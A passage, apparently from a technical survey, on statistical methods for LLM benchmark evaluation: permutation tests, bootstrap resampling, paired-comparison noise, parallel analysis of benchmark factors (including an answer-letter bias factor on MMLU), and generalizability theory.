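Score comparisons are affected by how much more correlated related models are than unrelated ones, because the correlation common to all pairs mostly reflects shared question difficulty, which cancels in the comparison. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, correlated the question-by-question scores of 17 models that answer questions about images and found average correlations of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, read 15 models' judgments of false claims from their internal activations and found error correlations of 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them.

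The family effect isn't always detectable. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Their errors on the same questions correlated at about 0.65 by measures that limit the influence of extreme answers, but the errors were not distinguishably more similar between models from the same family than between models from different families.

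Correlations between pairs also miss some of the dependence between models. Across 67 frontier models, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that every model fails at once 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as pairwise correlations imply on open-ended math, coding and science questions. This extra dependence doesn't affect the between-model variance, which depends only on pairs, but it can affect an exact significance test.

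### What the variance says about other models

Suppose a leaderboard has 20 models in four families of five, and half of the capability variance of 0.0025 lies between families. Two siblings' capabilities then have a correlation of 0.5, while models from different families are unrelated. The expected variance among the 20 true capabilities is

$$\sigma_c^2\,(1-\bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average correlation over all pairs. Of the 190 pairs, 40 are siblings, so $\bar r=0.105$ and the expected variance is 0.0022. This correctly describes the spread of a leaderboard with this mix of families, but it is about 10% too low for a population of unrelated models.

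The estimate is also less certain. The differences among 20 models can vary in 19 independent directions. Here three of those directions concern differences between families and have a variance of $3\sigma_c^2$ each, and the other 16 concern differences within families and have a variance of $0.5\sigma_c^2$ each. The effective number of directions, or degrees of freedom, is the squared sum of these variances divided by the sum of their squares:

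$$\frac{(3\times3+16\times0.5)^2}{3\times3^2+16\times0.5^2}=\frac{289}{31}\approx 9.3$$

So even with unlimited questions, these 20 models give an estimate about as uncertain as one from ten unrelated models.

The error bar on the difference between two models' scores also depends on whether the models are related. If their scores on a question each have variance $v$ and have correlation $\rho$, the difference has variance $2v(1-\rho)$. With Bugaud's correlations, this is $0.66v$ for siblings and $0.94v$ for other pairs, so the standard error is 16% smaller for siblings. The noise level from a shuffle averages over all pairs, so an error bar based on it will be somewhat too wide for siblings and too narrow for other pairs.

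### A permutation test that rejects too often

A permutation test checks whether the models differ at all by comparing the between-model variance $V$ of the real table with that of many shuffled tables. The p-value is the share of these tables, including the real one, whose $V$ is at least as large as the real table's. A test at the 5% level rejects the hypothesis that the models are equal if the p-value is 5% or less.

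*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes permutation tests as tests of exchangeability, which is a stronger condition than equal capability. Equally capable models can be non-exchangeable because some of them are related, and the test may then reject the null hypothesis for that reason alone.

Take ten equally capable models that form two families of five identical copies. Let $x_q$ and $y_q$ be the two families' scores on question $q$ after we subtract its difficulty. Assume that they are independent, with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. If the families' averages over $n$ questions differ by $D$, five models lie $D/2$ above the overall average and five lie $D/2$ below it, so

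$$V=\frac{10\,(D/2)^2}{9}=\frac{5D^2}{18}$$

The variance of $D$ is $2\tau^2/n$, which gives an expected $V$ of $5\tau^2/(9n)$.

The variance within a question's column is $5(x_q-y_q)^2/18$, which averages $5\tau^2/9$. Dividing by $n$ gives the expected shuffled variance, $5\tau^2/(9n)$, so the shuffle leaves the noise level unchanged.

However, the two variances have different distributions. With many questions, $D$ is approximately normal, so the real $V$, divided by its expected value, behaves like the square of one standard normal variable. It has one degree of freedom because only the gap between the families can vary. The shuffle breaks up the copies and leaves ten rows that can differ in nine independent directions. The shuffled variance, divided by its expected value, therefore behaves like the average of nine squared standard normal variables.

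An average of nine squares stays fairly close to 1 and exceeds 1.88 only 5% of the time, so the test rejects above 1.88. A single square exceeds 1.88 whenever the normal variable is above 1.37 or below −1.37, which happens 17% of the time. The nominal 5% test therefore rejects a true hypothesis 17% of the time, and a nominal 1% test does so 12% of the time. Adding more copies to both families raises the 5% test's false rejection rate toward a limit of 32%.

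Identical copies are an extreme case. With Bugaud's correlations of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them, two families of five models each would raise the false-positive rate to only about 7%. If models within a family correlated at 0.9, as successive versions of one model might, the rate would be about 14%.

We can avoid the problem by keeping siblings' scores together and exchanging whole families on each question, if the families are the same size and have the same internal correlations. This tests whether the families are equally capable, but it can't detect differences between siblings.

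### Swapping the scores of two models

With two models, the within-question shuffle flips a coin for each question to decide whether to swap the models' scores. When scores are 0 or 1, only the questions that exactly one model solved affect the result. Suppose A alone solved 15 questions and B alone solved 5. If A and B had been equally likely to be the one that solved each of these 20 questions, a split at least this uneven would occur 4.1% of the time.

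This test is exact when each model answers each question once and the questions are independent draws from a pool. Each model's accuracy is the probability that both models are right plus the probability that only that model is right. If A and B have equal accuracy, "only A is right" and "only B is right" must be equally likely, so swapping the scores doesn't change their joint distribution. This holds however closely related the models are, although similar models disagree on fewer questions.

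Wang shows that this test, known as the sign test, gives nearly the same answer as resampling the questions when the models disagree on many of them. If A wins on $W_A$ questions and B on $W_B$, both methods lead to

$$z=\frac{W_A-W_B}{\sqrt{W_A+W_B}}$$

In the example, $z$ is 2.24, which gives a p-value of 2.5%. The exact p-value is 4.1%, so with only 20 disagreements it is better to calculate the exact p-value from the coin flips.

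Averaging several runs makes the scores more precise, but equal accuracy no longer guarantees that the swap test is exact. Suppose there are so many runs that rerun noise is negligible. A scores 0.1 higher than B on 90% of the questions in a pool, and B scores 0.9 higher than A on the other 10%. The models are equally accurate because $0.9\times0.1=0.1\times0.9$. But a benchmark of 30 questions drawn from this pool has an 18% chance of including at most one question that favors B, and in those cases A is significantly better at the 5% level under the swap test. The test's overall false-positive rate is about 19%. With 500 questions, the rate is close to the nominal 5% because the average difference is nearly normally distributed.

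Clustered questions can make a permutation test reject too often. Suppose there are ten questions about each passage, and the differences between A's and B's scores have a correlation of 0.2 within a passage. The variance of the average difference is then $1+9\times0.2=2.8$ times what it would be for independent questions. Swapping scores separately for each question breaks this correlation, so a nominal 5% test rejects a true null hypothesis about 24% of the time, however many passages there are.

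Flipping one coin per passage and swapping all the scores on that passage together preserves these correlations. The test is exact if a total difference of any given size on a passage is equally likely to favor either model. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee this, since A might be slightly better on most passages and much worse on a few, but the error again shrinks as the number of passages grows. With only five passages, there are 32 possible arrangements, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 6.25%, and a test at the 5% level can never reject the null hypothesis.

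Clustered standard errors use the same idea without permutations. If $d_i$ is the difference between two models' scores on question $i$ and $\bar d$ is the average difference, Miller's formula for paired comparisons is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{clusters}}\Bigl(\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{cluster}}(d_i-\bar d)\Bigr)^2}$$

For example, suppose four passages have three questions each, with these differences:

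| Passage | Differences, A minus B | Sum | Sum after subtracting $\bar d$ from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | −1, 0, 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −1 |

A leads by an average of 4/12, or 33 points. The clustered standard error is $\sqrt{4+1+4+1}/12$, or 26 points, compared with 19 points if we treat the 12 questions as independent. Four clusters are too few for a reliable standard error, though. Swapping whole passages gives the same variance formula, but without subtracting $\bar d$. The two methods therefore agree closely when there are many clusters and the gap between the models is small.

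### What theory offers when exchangeability fails

The usual proof that a permutation test is valid requires the real table and all its shuffled copies to be exchangeable as a group. Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Monte Carlo testing*, assume only that, when the null hypothesis is true, the real data and any one copy are independent draws from the same distribution given some hidden variable. A test at level $\alpha$ then rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most $2\alpha$, for any number of copies. They apply this to balanced permutation tests, which use only rearrangements that mix the groups evenly.

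The two-family test can't meet their condition, because it rejects 17% of the time and would reject at most 10% of the time if the condition held. The rows come in identical copies before the shuffle but almost never do afterwards, so the real and shuffled tables have different distributions.

Other guarantees depend on how far the data are from exchangeable. The usual measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Barber and Ramdas prove that if every shuffled copy's distribution is within $\varepsilon$ of the correct one, the false-positive rate is at most $\alpha+\varepsilon$. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Group Permutation Testing in Linear Model*, prove a similar result for tests of one regression coefficient. The error in their weighted tests grows smoothly with the distance between the noise and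 its permuted versions. They also show that for a common type of regression test, the limit of $2\alpha$ cannot be improved without further assumptions, even if the noise is exchangeable.

These bounds are of little use for a long benchmark with related models. In the two-family example, identical rows are certain before the shuffle and almost impossible after it, so the distance is almost 1. The bound on the false-positive rate is then about $0.05+1$, which is uninformative because a rate can't exceed 1. Even weak family correlations add up to a large distance over 500 questions, although they may raise the actual false-positive rate only from 5% to 7%. It is more informative to simulate equally capable models with plausible family correlations and count how often the test rejects.

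### Resampling models and questions

An error bar shows how much a result might have changed with a different sample. The bootstrap estimates this by drawing new samples from the existing data, with replacement, and recalculating the result each time. In a score table, both models and questions can be resampled.

Consider the overall average in the running example, with 20 unrelated models, 500 questions, a capability variance of 0.0025, a residual variance of 0.15 and a difficulty variance of 0.05. Its true variance is

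$$\frac{0.0025}{20}+\frac{0.05}{500}+\frac{0.15}{10{,}000}=0.00024$$

which gives a standard error of 1.5 points. A bootstrap that draws 10,000 individual scores treats them as independent and gives 0.45 points. Owen (2007), in *The Pigeonhole Bootstrap*, instead draws 20 rows and 500 columns separately and keeps the scores where they cross. A model that is drawn twice appears as two rows. On a complete table this gets the model and question parts almost right but roughly triples the residual part. Here it gives 1.6 points on average.

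The tripling matters little when models or questions account for most of the variance, but ignoring rows and columns can cause a much larger error. In Owen's example of 100 million Netflix ratings, resampling individual ratings would underestimate the variance due to differences between movies by a factor of about 56,000.

Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap can be exact for such tables. *Bootstrapping Data Arrays of Arbitrary Order* (Owen and Eckles, 2012) explains that no method in a very broad class of resampling schemes gives an unbiased estimate of the variance of the overall average, even when the table is complete and the effects are additive. *Inference for High-Dimensional Exchangeable Arrays* (Chiang, Kato and Sasaki, 2020) adds that the error doesn't vanish in large samples.

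A small calculation shows where the difficulty comes from. For $M$ models and $n$ questions, the natural unbiased estimate is

$$\frac{MS_{\text{models}}+MS_{\text{questions}}-MS_{\text{residual}}}{Mn}$$

where each $MS$ is a mean square from the analysis of variance. The subtraction is necessary because the first two terms both include residual noise, which should count only once. If model A solves only Q1 and model B solves only Q2, both models and both questions average 0.5. The first two terms are then 0 and the third is 1, so the estimate is −1/4. But the spread of resampled averages can never be negative, so no resampling scheme can reproduce this formula.

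Owen suggests subtracting twice the naive bootstrap variance to remove the excess, although the result can be negative. Chiang and colleagues multiply the deviations of the row and column averages by random normal numbers instead of resampling scores. By the same kind of calculation, their method counts the residual part about twice instead of three times and gives nearly 1.6 points here.

The pigeonhole bootstrap needs two corrections when used for capability variance, which the shuffle estimates as the average covariance between different questions. Two columns of a resampled table are copies of the same question with probability 1/500, and their covariance then includes the whole residual variance. This raises the average resampled estimate by $0.15/500=0.0003$, or 12%. Leaving out pairs of copied columns removes this error. Drawing models with replacement lowers the estimate by a twentieth,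 and multiplying by 20/19 corrects this.

If models come in families, the bootstrap should resample whole families, because models in the same family aren't independent samples from the population. Tieman and Markou resample models instead of pairs for a similar reason, since each of their 38 models appears in 37 of the 703 pairs. With only four families, however, the bootstrap has too few units to give a trustworthy interval for models in general.

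Owen and Eckles extend the method to tables with more dimensions, such as models, questions and judges. Drawing each dimension separately multiplies the variance of an effect that involves $k$ of them by roughly $2^k-1$. The variance of a model-by-judge effect would be multiplied by about three, and that of a residual that depends on all three dimensions by about seven.

### How noisy are real comparisons?

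To compare two particular models, we can keep them fixed and let only the questions and answers vary. Wang measured the noise in such comparisons for more than 100,000 pairs of models. A paired comparison uses the difference between the models' scores on each question, while an unpaired one treats the two sets of scores as unrelated. These are the figures for two typical models that solve about half of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems:

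| Comparison | Standard error of the difference (points) | Gap needed for significance at 5% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one run | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over runs | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Pairing and averaging together let researchers detect gaps about a quarter as large as they could otherwise. The unpaired intervals in the report on Meta's Llama 3 models are about ±7 points on this benchmark, so two models would need to differ by about 10 points for an unpaired comparison to detect the gap.

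Wang found that when each model answers each question once, the total noise in a paired comparison is quite predictable. If two models both have accuracy near $p$, the variance of the difference between their scores on a question is usually close to $p(1-p)$. The variance would be twice as large if the models answered unrelated questions.

Wang explains the pattern by assuming that both models have the same chance of solving any given question, and that this chance varies between questions according to a beta distribution with parameters $p$ and $1-p$. The variance due to difficulty is then $p(1-p)/2$. Both models share it, so the variance of the difference is

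$$2p(1-p)-2\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{2}=p(1-p)$$

For 164 questions and $p=0.5$, the rule gives a standard error of 3.9 points, which matches the table. Two outlying results on SWE-bench Verified don't follow the rule. Both came from SWE-Fixer, whose developers had applied a fixed filter instead of generating new answers.

The split between rerun noise and question-sampling noise depends on the setting. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, rerun noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and question-sampling noise was larger at 0.2, but total noise was about the same at both temperatures. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, the question-sampling part of the standard error was typically less than half the rerun part.

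Estimates of rerun noise from a few overall scores are very imprecise. Wang gives the example of a model that answers 100 questions five times, with a 50% chance of being right each time. Estimating rerun noise from the variance of the five average scores gives a typical error of about 71%. Calculating the variance within each question and then averaging reduces the error to about 3%, but this method assumes that answers in the same run are independent. That assumption can fail when answers share a seed, or when comparing models trained with different random seeds, because one training seed affects every answer.

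Paired comparisons help most when the models are closely related. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, testing both repeatedly on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Run B scored higher throughout training, but that lead alone doesn't show that B would do better on new tasks, because every test used the same 500. An unpaired analysis couldn't separate the runs. A paired analysis with one answer per task gave $z=1.7$, or a p-value of about 9%. Averaging each task's scores over five consecutive checkpoints raised $z$ to 3.5, or a p-value of about 0.05%.

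The improvement is about what we would expect, because the question-sampling part of the standard error was only about a sixth of the rerun part. If rerun noise has a variance of 1, averaging five independent answers lowers the total variance from $1+1/36$ to $1/5+1/36$. The standard error falls by slightly more than half, which would raise $z$ from 1.7 to 3.6. This calculation treats the five checkpoints as reruns of one model. If a training update helped or hurt the model on many tasks and the effect lasted for several checkpoints, their errors would be correlated, and the p-value of 0.05% would be too low.

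## Can shuffling show how many capabilities a benchmark measures?

A benchmark may measure several skills, but so far we have treated capability as a single quantity and counted a model's other strengths and weaknesses as interaction. If some models are unusually good at law and others at physics, scores on law questions will rise and fall together across models, and so will scores on physics questions. Statisticians call a pattern like this a factor. Parallel analysis, the method Dobriban studied, uses the within-question shuffle to count factors.

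### Counting factors with shuffled tables

Subtract each question's average from its column, then give every question a weight, positive or negative, so that the squared weights add up to 1. Each model now has a weighted total. The largest variance these totals can have, over all possible weights, is the first eigenvalue of the questions' covariance matrix, and it measures the strongest factor. The second eigenvalue is the largest variance possible with weights uncorrelated with the first set, and so on. (Many papers use the table's singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues.)

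Even unrelated questions produce some large eigenvalues by chance. Dobriban and Owen (2017) describe the usual way to allow for this in *Deterministic parallel analysis*. The method makes 19 shuffled copies of the table, shuffling each column separately, and calculates the eigenvalues of each copy. It keeps the first factor if its eigenvalue is larger than the first eigenvalue of every copy. It then compares the second eigenvalue with the copies' second eigenvalues, and continues until a factor fails. If nothing links the questions, the real table has a 1 in 20 chance of having the largest first eigenvalue of the 20 tables, so a false first factor appears 5% of the time.

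Parallel analysis uses the same shuffle as the shuffle estimator, but it looks for the question weights that give the largest variance instead of weighting all questions equally. This makes chance patterns harder to rule out. In the earlier table of four models and four questions, a quarter of the 96 possible shuffles have row averages that vary as much as the real ones, but three-quarters have a first eigenvalue at least as large as the real table's 0.57, so four models are too few to establish even one factor.

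### When does it work?

Dobriban proved that in large tables, parallel analysis keeps the factors that are clearly stronger than the noise and drops those that are clearly weaker. The two main conditions are that shuffling leaves the whole distribution of the noise unchanged, not just the noise level, and that each factor affects many questions. If a factor affects only one question, shuffling reorders a single column and leaves the factor as strong as before. This second condition is easy to meet, since in a simulation with 300 variables, affecting about six of them was usually enough.

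Noise shared between questions can be mistaken for a factor, but it often goes undetected when it is weak. In the standard theory for large tables with equal noise on every question, a factor is detectable only if the variance it adds to its weighted total is more than $\sqrt{n/M}$ times the noise variance of one score, where $n$ is the number of questions and $M$ is the number of models.

In the running example, capability adds $500\times0.0025=1.25$ and the noise variance is 0.15. The ratio is 8.3, so about eight models are enough to detect capability. With five prompt templates of 100 questions each, a template effect adds $100\times0.0004=0.04$. The ratio is then 0.27, and detecting the template effect would take about 7,000 models. With a single template, the effect merges with the first factor. So finding only one factor doesn't show that a benchmark is free of shared noise, or that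 the factor is pure capability.

### How a strong factor hides weaker ones

Shuffling turns a factor into noise without making it any smaller. A very strong factor therefore raises the eigenvalues of the shuffled tables, which can then exceed the eigenvalue of a weaker factor that stands out from the real noise. Dobriban calls this shadowing. In a simulation with two factors, parallel analysis nearly always found both until one was about four times as strong as the other. Once it was about six times as strong, parallel analysis always missed the weaker one.

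Dobriban and Owen give overall ability in educational testing as a typical example of such a factor. To correct for this, they estimate the strongest factor, subtract it from the table and look for others in what remains. This finds more of the hidden factors, but the number it finds is less stable.

AI benchmarks have the same problem. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed the total scores of 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work. The first component explained 79.4% of the variance, and parallel analysis kept only one factor. But the 12 eigenvalues must add up to 12, so the first leaves only about 2.5 for the other 11. In random data of this size, the second eigenvalue is often about 1.5. To be kept, a second factor would therefore have needed about 60% of the remaining variance.

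Zhu also tested whether several factors predict scores on a left-out benchmark better than one does. With linear prediction methods, using three factors instead of one lowered the mean squared error on the four professional benchmarks by 0.037, where scores have a variance of 1 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). That interval is probably too narrow, because the same base model can appear several times at different reasoning settings. With tree-based methods, one factor did better. Still, the linear result is some evidence that parallel analysis missed useful structure.

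### Comparing the data with a single skill

Shuffled tables are the wrong comparison once we know that some models are better than others. They show what to expect if the models have no skill at all, whereas we want to know whether one skill is enough. Ali, whose eigenvalue test for single models appeared earlier, therefore compares different models with simulated tables that contain exactly one skill. In the simplest version, model $m$ solves question $q$ with probability

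$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-k_q(\theta_m-b_q)}}$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's skill, $b_q$ is the question's difficulty and $k_q$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Ali fits this formula to the real scores, simulates many tables from it and checks whether the real second eigenvalue is above the 99th percentile of the simulated ones. Other versions give every question the same $k_q$ or allow for lucky guesses. Ali uses a version only if it reproduces the size of the first eigenvalue, since a formula that gets the main skill wrong is a poor guide to what lies beyond it.

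One-skill simulations also account for a spurious second factor that appears when scores can only be 0 or 1. Suppose models differ in a single skill and solve every question below their level. Four questions have success rates of 90%, 80%, 20% and 10%:

| | 90% | 80% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 80% | 0.67 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 20% | 0.17 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.67 |
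| 10% | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1 |

The two easy questions correlate strongly, as do the two hard ones, but easy and hard questions correlate weakly because they separate different models. The second eigenvalue is 1.32. Someone might conclude that the test measures an "easy" skill and a "hard" skill, and with enough models, parallel analysis would keep both.

The effect can be large in real data. For one of Ali's tables, independent answers should produce no eigenvalue above about 25.4, but tables simulated with a single skill had a median second eigenvalue of 28.2.

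### A factor that followed the answer letter

Ali tested 24 models from ten families, with 0.5 to 22 billion parameters. Each model answered the same 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU with the options in four different orders. With the options in their original order, the first factor was general skill, since the models' scores on it correlated at 0.94 with their accuracy. The second eigenvalue was 49.9, which is larger than a single skill could produce, even with guessing.

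Reordering the answer options indicates that a second factor on MMLU reflects a preference for certain answer letters, though it could easily be mistaken for a field of knowledge. Suppose the correct answer to a question moves from B to C. If the factor reflects the question's content, the question should keep its old weight. If it reflects a letter preference, the question should take on the typical weight of questions whose answer was originally C. Across the three new orders, the weights correlated at 0.60 to 0.64 with the letter prediction and at −0.06 to 0.16 with the content prediction.

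Much of this factor came from one small model. Llama-3.2-1B answered A in 81% of its original replies, which looked like skill on the questions whose answer was A. Without this model, the second eigenvalue fell to 35.0, within the range for one skill. Removing any other single model left the eigenvalue between 47.1 and 52.4. Some smaller structure remained without Llama-3.2-1B, including a weaker letter pattern in the third factor.

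As in the shared-seed experiment, the letter preference nearly cancels in the average scores, because each letter was correct on 118 to 129 of the 500 questions. Parallel analysis can still detect it because it doesn't weight all questions equally.

To remove the effect of guessing, Ali next counted a question as solved only if the model got it right in all four orders. A model that guesses by letter then has at most a 1 in 256 chance of solving a question, no matter which letters it favors. The second eigenvalue was now 29.0, about what one skill produces.

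A joint test of the second, third and fourth eigenvalues still found slightly more structure than a single skill would explain, with p-values of 0.026 and 0.041 under two statistical models that assume one skill. After a correction for the test's tendency to reject too often, the p-values ranged from 0.017 to 0.057. The excess depended on closely related models in the benchmark sample, which included four groups that each consisted of successive releases or fine-tuned versions of one model. Keeping only one member of each group made the result nonsignificant in all 24 possible combinations, but it remained significant in all 24 trials that removed the same number of other models at random.

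The two pairs that mattered most were Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B. Their errors were the most strongly correlated of all 276 pairs after accounting for skill. As in the earlier example of two families of copies, a few related models can make a table look more structured than its questions are. But removing only Llama-3.2-1B also made the result non-significant, as did dropping the 217 questions with an unreadable reply, so the cause remains uncertain.

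These results don't show that MMLU measures only one skill. In simulations where a second skill affected 125 science and math questions, the joint test detected it more than 90% of the time when it was as strong as the first, but only about a fifth of the time when it was half as strong. The study also covers just 24 fairly small models and one benchmark, and Ali chose several of the analyses after seeing the data.

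### How many skills do other studies find?

The answer depends heavily on the counting rule. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, studied 22 benchmarks with a measure they call effective dimensionality, the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It equals 5 if five factors are equally strong and the rest are zero. They compared it with parallel analysis and with Kaiser's rule, which keeps every eigenvalue above 1:

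| Benchmark | Effective dimensionality | Parallel analysis | Kaiser's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 28.9 | 9 | 43 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.9 | 4 | 27 |
| LiveCodeBench | 6.2 | 3 | 6 |

A high effective dimensionality can also come from noise. By Sha and Zhao's formula, a table of random answers the size of BigCodeBench's (1,140 tasks and 153 models) would have an effective dimensionality of about 135. They therefore treat the measure as an upper bound. They also checked whether BigCodeBench's factors reappear in different halves of the models. The first factor did, the second did only marginally, and the rest were unstable.

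Their parallel analysis still compares the data with models that have no skill, so some of the nine factors may come from the 0/1 scores. Others may come from related models. BigCodeBench's second factor separates models specialized for code from general-purpose models, and its sixth separates the Llama-3-70B family from models of GPT-4's class. Splitting the models at random doesn't rule out family effects, because models from the same family can land in both halves. Sha and Zhao repeated some analyses within the Qwen and Llama families, but those analyses used total scores on six benchmarks rather than scores on single tasks.

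*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight skills, including "long-document comprehension" and "social and ethical judgment", based on the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. They chose the number using Kaiser's rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, and by requiring the factors to explain 85% of the variance. Kaiser's rule keeps too many factors for a table of this size, since even 44 unrelated tasks would give well over a dozen eigenvalues above 1. They reduced one format effect by averaging each score over three prompts. But a single language model graded all 19 tasks with open-ended answers, so its grading biases could make scores on those tasks correlate and be mistaken for a skill.

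At the other extreme, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used parallel analysis on 156 models' total scores on ten benchmarks and found one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also found one factor, using Kaiser's rule on only 19 models and five benchmarks. Total scores average out many narrow strengths, and a dominant factor can hide others, so these results are better evidence that a strong general factor exists than that there are no other factors.

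Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* shows how hard it can be to interpret a factor that survives. Parallel analysis found one large component and a second of borderline significance. The second gave positive weight to tasks done by agents and negative weight to vision and some very hard math. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. Epoch AI sees this as a sign of Anthropic's priorities, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) treats it as evidence that a single number can't fully describe a model. But the component could also reflect similarities among related models rather than a single skill. Epoch AI kept only the best score among each model's reasoning settings, which removed some near-copies but left successive Claude versions in the data. It also filled in missing scores from similar models, which can make related models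 look even more alike.

Few of these studies deal with related models directly. Hardy and colleagues warn that fine-tuned and merged models on the Open LLM Leaderboard are not independent and can bias the apparent structure toward the largest families. In their later analyses, they adjust for who submitted each model, but they don't do so when comparing possible sets of factors.

A factor that survives parallel analysis may therefore reflect a skill, the test's format or a family of similar models. Researchers can check for a format effect by changing the answer order, prompt or grader and seeing whether the factor changes too. To check for a family effect, they can keep only one model per family and, ideally, compare the result with what happens when they remove the same number of models at random, as Ali did. If the factor passes both checks and also predicts scores on new questions written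 to require the supposed skill, a skill is the best explanation. However, a real skill can fail the family check if only one developer has trained for it, because no unrelated model would show the same pattern.

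## When is an explicit variance model better than shuffling?

If every model is tested with the same template, judge and harness, rearranging the scores can't show how the models would do under other conditions. To find out, evaluators have to vary those conditions. They can then fit a statistical model with a separate variance for each source, such as templates, judges and reruns.

### Generalizability theory

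The standard framework for modeling variance explicitly is generalizability theory, which Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book. The analyst first specifies the object of measurement, here the AI models, and the facets, which are the conditions a result should generalize over. A G study (generalizability study) estimates the variance from each facet and interaction. A D study (decision study) uses these variances to predict how reliable other test designs would be.

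In the earlier example, model A scored 74 and 62 under two templates and model B scored 66 and 60. After we subtract the model averages and template effects, each of the four leftovers is 1.5 or −1.5, and their squares add up to 9. Once we know one leftover, the other three follow, so we divide by one and estimate the model-by-template variance as 9. The models' averages, 68 and 63, have a variance of 12.5. Averaging over two templates leaves $9/2=4.5$ of template noise in that figure, so the estimated capability variance is 8. Real studies need more models and templates, but the arithmetic is the same.

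This design is crossed, because we run every model with every template. In a nested design, each level of one facet occurs with only one level of another. When we split the 500 questions of the running example into five blocks and gave each block its own template, we nested the questions within templates. Nesting takes fewer model calls, but if each block also covers a different topic, we can't tell whether a model's low score on a block is due to the template or the topic.

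The choice also affects what a study can detect. Romanou and colleagues nest the altered versions of a question within that question, so their analysis treats a typo in one question as unrelated to a typo in the next. It therefore has no term for a type of change that lowers a model's scores on many questions at once, which is the effect that remains after averaging.

### When one shuffle isn't enough

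Suppose each of the five templates in the running example is now used on all 500 questions, so each model gives 2,500 answers. As before, 0.10 of the residual variance of 0.15 is rerun noise. The other 0.05 is interaction between models and questions, which we assume is the same under every template. The noise level is

$$\frac{0.0004}{5}+\frac{0.05}{500}+\frac{0.10}{2500}=0.00022$$

The model-by-template effect now contributes 0.00008 instead of 0.0004, and the signal share is $0.0025/0.00272=0.919$.

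The crossed design also lets us measure each source, because two scores covary across models only through what they share:

| Two scores from the same model | Shared sources | Expected covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, different templates | capability | 0.0025 |
| Different questions, same template | capability, template effect | 0.0029 |
| Same question, different templates | capability, interaction | 0.0525 |

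Subtracting the first covariance from the other two gives 0.0004 for the template effect and 0.05 for the interaction. In their study of agent leaderboards, Hardy and colleagues give the general rule that two sources can be separated only if some pairs of scores share one source without the other. With a single template, no such pairs exist for capability and the template effect.

No single shuffle gives the right answer here. Shuffling within questions, moving a model's five scores on a question together, gives 0.00258 because scores on different questions still share templates. Shuffling whole template blocks gives 0.0026 because every block contains the same questions. To preserve both kinds of noise, we would have to keep all the scores under a template together and all the scores on a question together. That would tie every score in a row to every other, so we could only move whole rows,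 which is trivial.

These errors are small with 500 questions, but with 30 agent tasks the block shuffle would add $0.05/30$, or 0.0017, to a capability variance of 0.0025. We could separate the sources by combining several shuffles, but on a complete table analysis of variance does the same thing in fewer steps.

### Estimating the variances

Evaluators usually estimate the variances with REML, the method that Benjamini and Yu compared with shuffling. On complete, balanced data, REML gives the same estimates as analysis of variance, unless analysis of variance gives a negative estimate. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* reports that the two methods agreed to three decimals on 7,200 simulated ratings, in which three language models graded 120 written requests under four prompts, five times each. REML can also handle missing ratings, and deleting 3% of the ratings at random changed no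 variance estimate by more than 0.001.

Analysis of variance, like shuffling, can give negative variance estimates. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, follows the common practice of replacing them with zero, which biases the results upward just as it does for the shuffle estimator. REML estimates are never negative, so they are similarly biased upward when the true variance is near zero.

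A variance is hard to estimate from a few conditions. In the simulated ratings, the estimated variance in severity among the three grading models was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The estimated variance of their disagreements about particular responses was more precise, at 0.154 with an interval from 0.126 to 0.191, because 120 responses provide many more comparisons.

Rankings depend on the variance of the model-by-template effect. In the running example, the five templates give only four independent comparisons of average template difficulty, but with 20 models there are $19\times4=76$ independent comparisons for the model-by-template effect. If the effects are normally distributed, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 0.0001, a quarter of the true value. With five models, it would be about half the true value.

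Once we have the variances, we can compare designs before paying for them:

| Design | Answers per model | Signal share |
|---|---|---|
| 500 questions, one template | 500 | 0.781 |
| 500 questions in five blocks, one template per block | 500 | 0.868 |
| 500 questions, one template, five runs | 2,500 | 0.822 |
| 2,500 questions, one template | 2,500 | 0.845 |
| 500 questions, each under all five templates | 2,500 | 0.919 |
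| 2,500 questions in five blocks, one template per block | 2,500 | 0.947 |

Using five templates on the original questions is better than rerunning one template five times, and it requires no extra calls. New questions help more than repeating old ones, but many agent benchmarks have no more tasks to add. In that case, crossing templates with the existing tasks makes better use of them.

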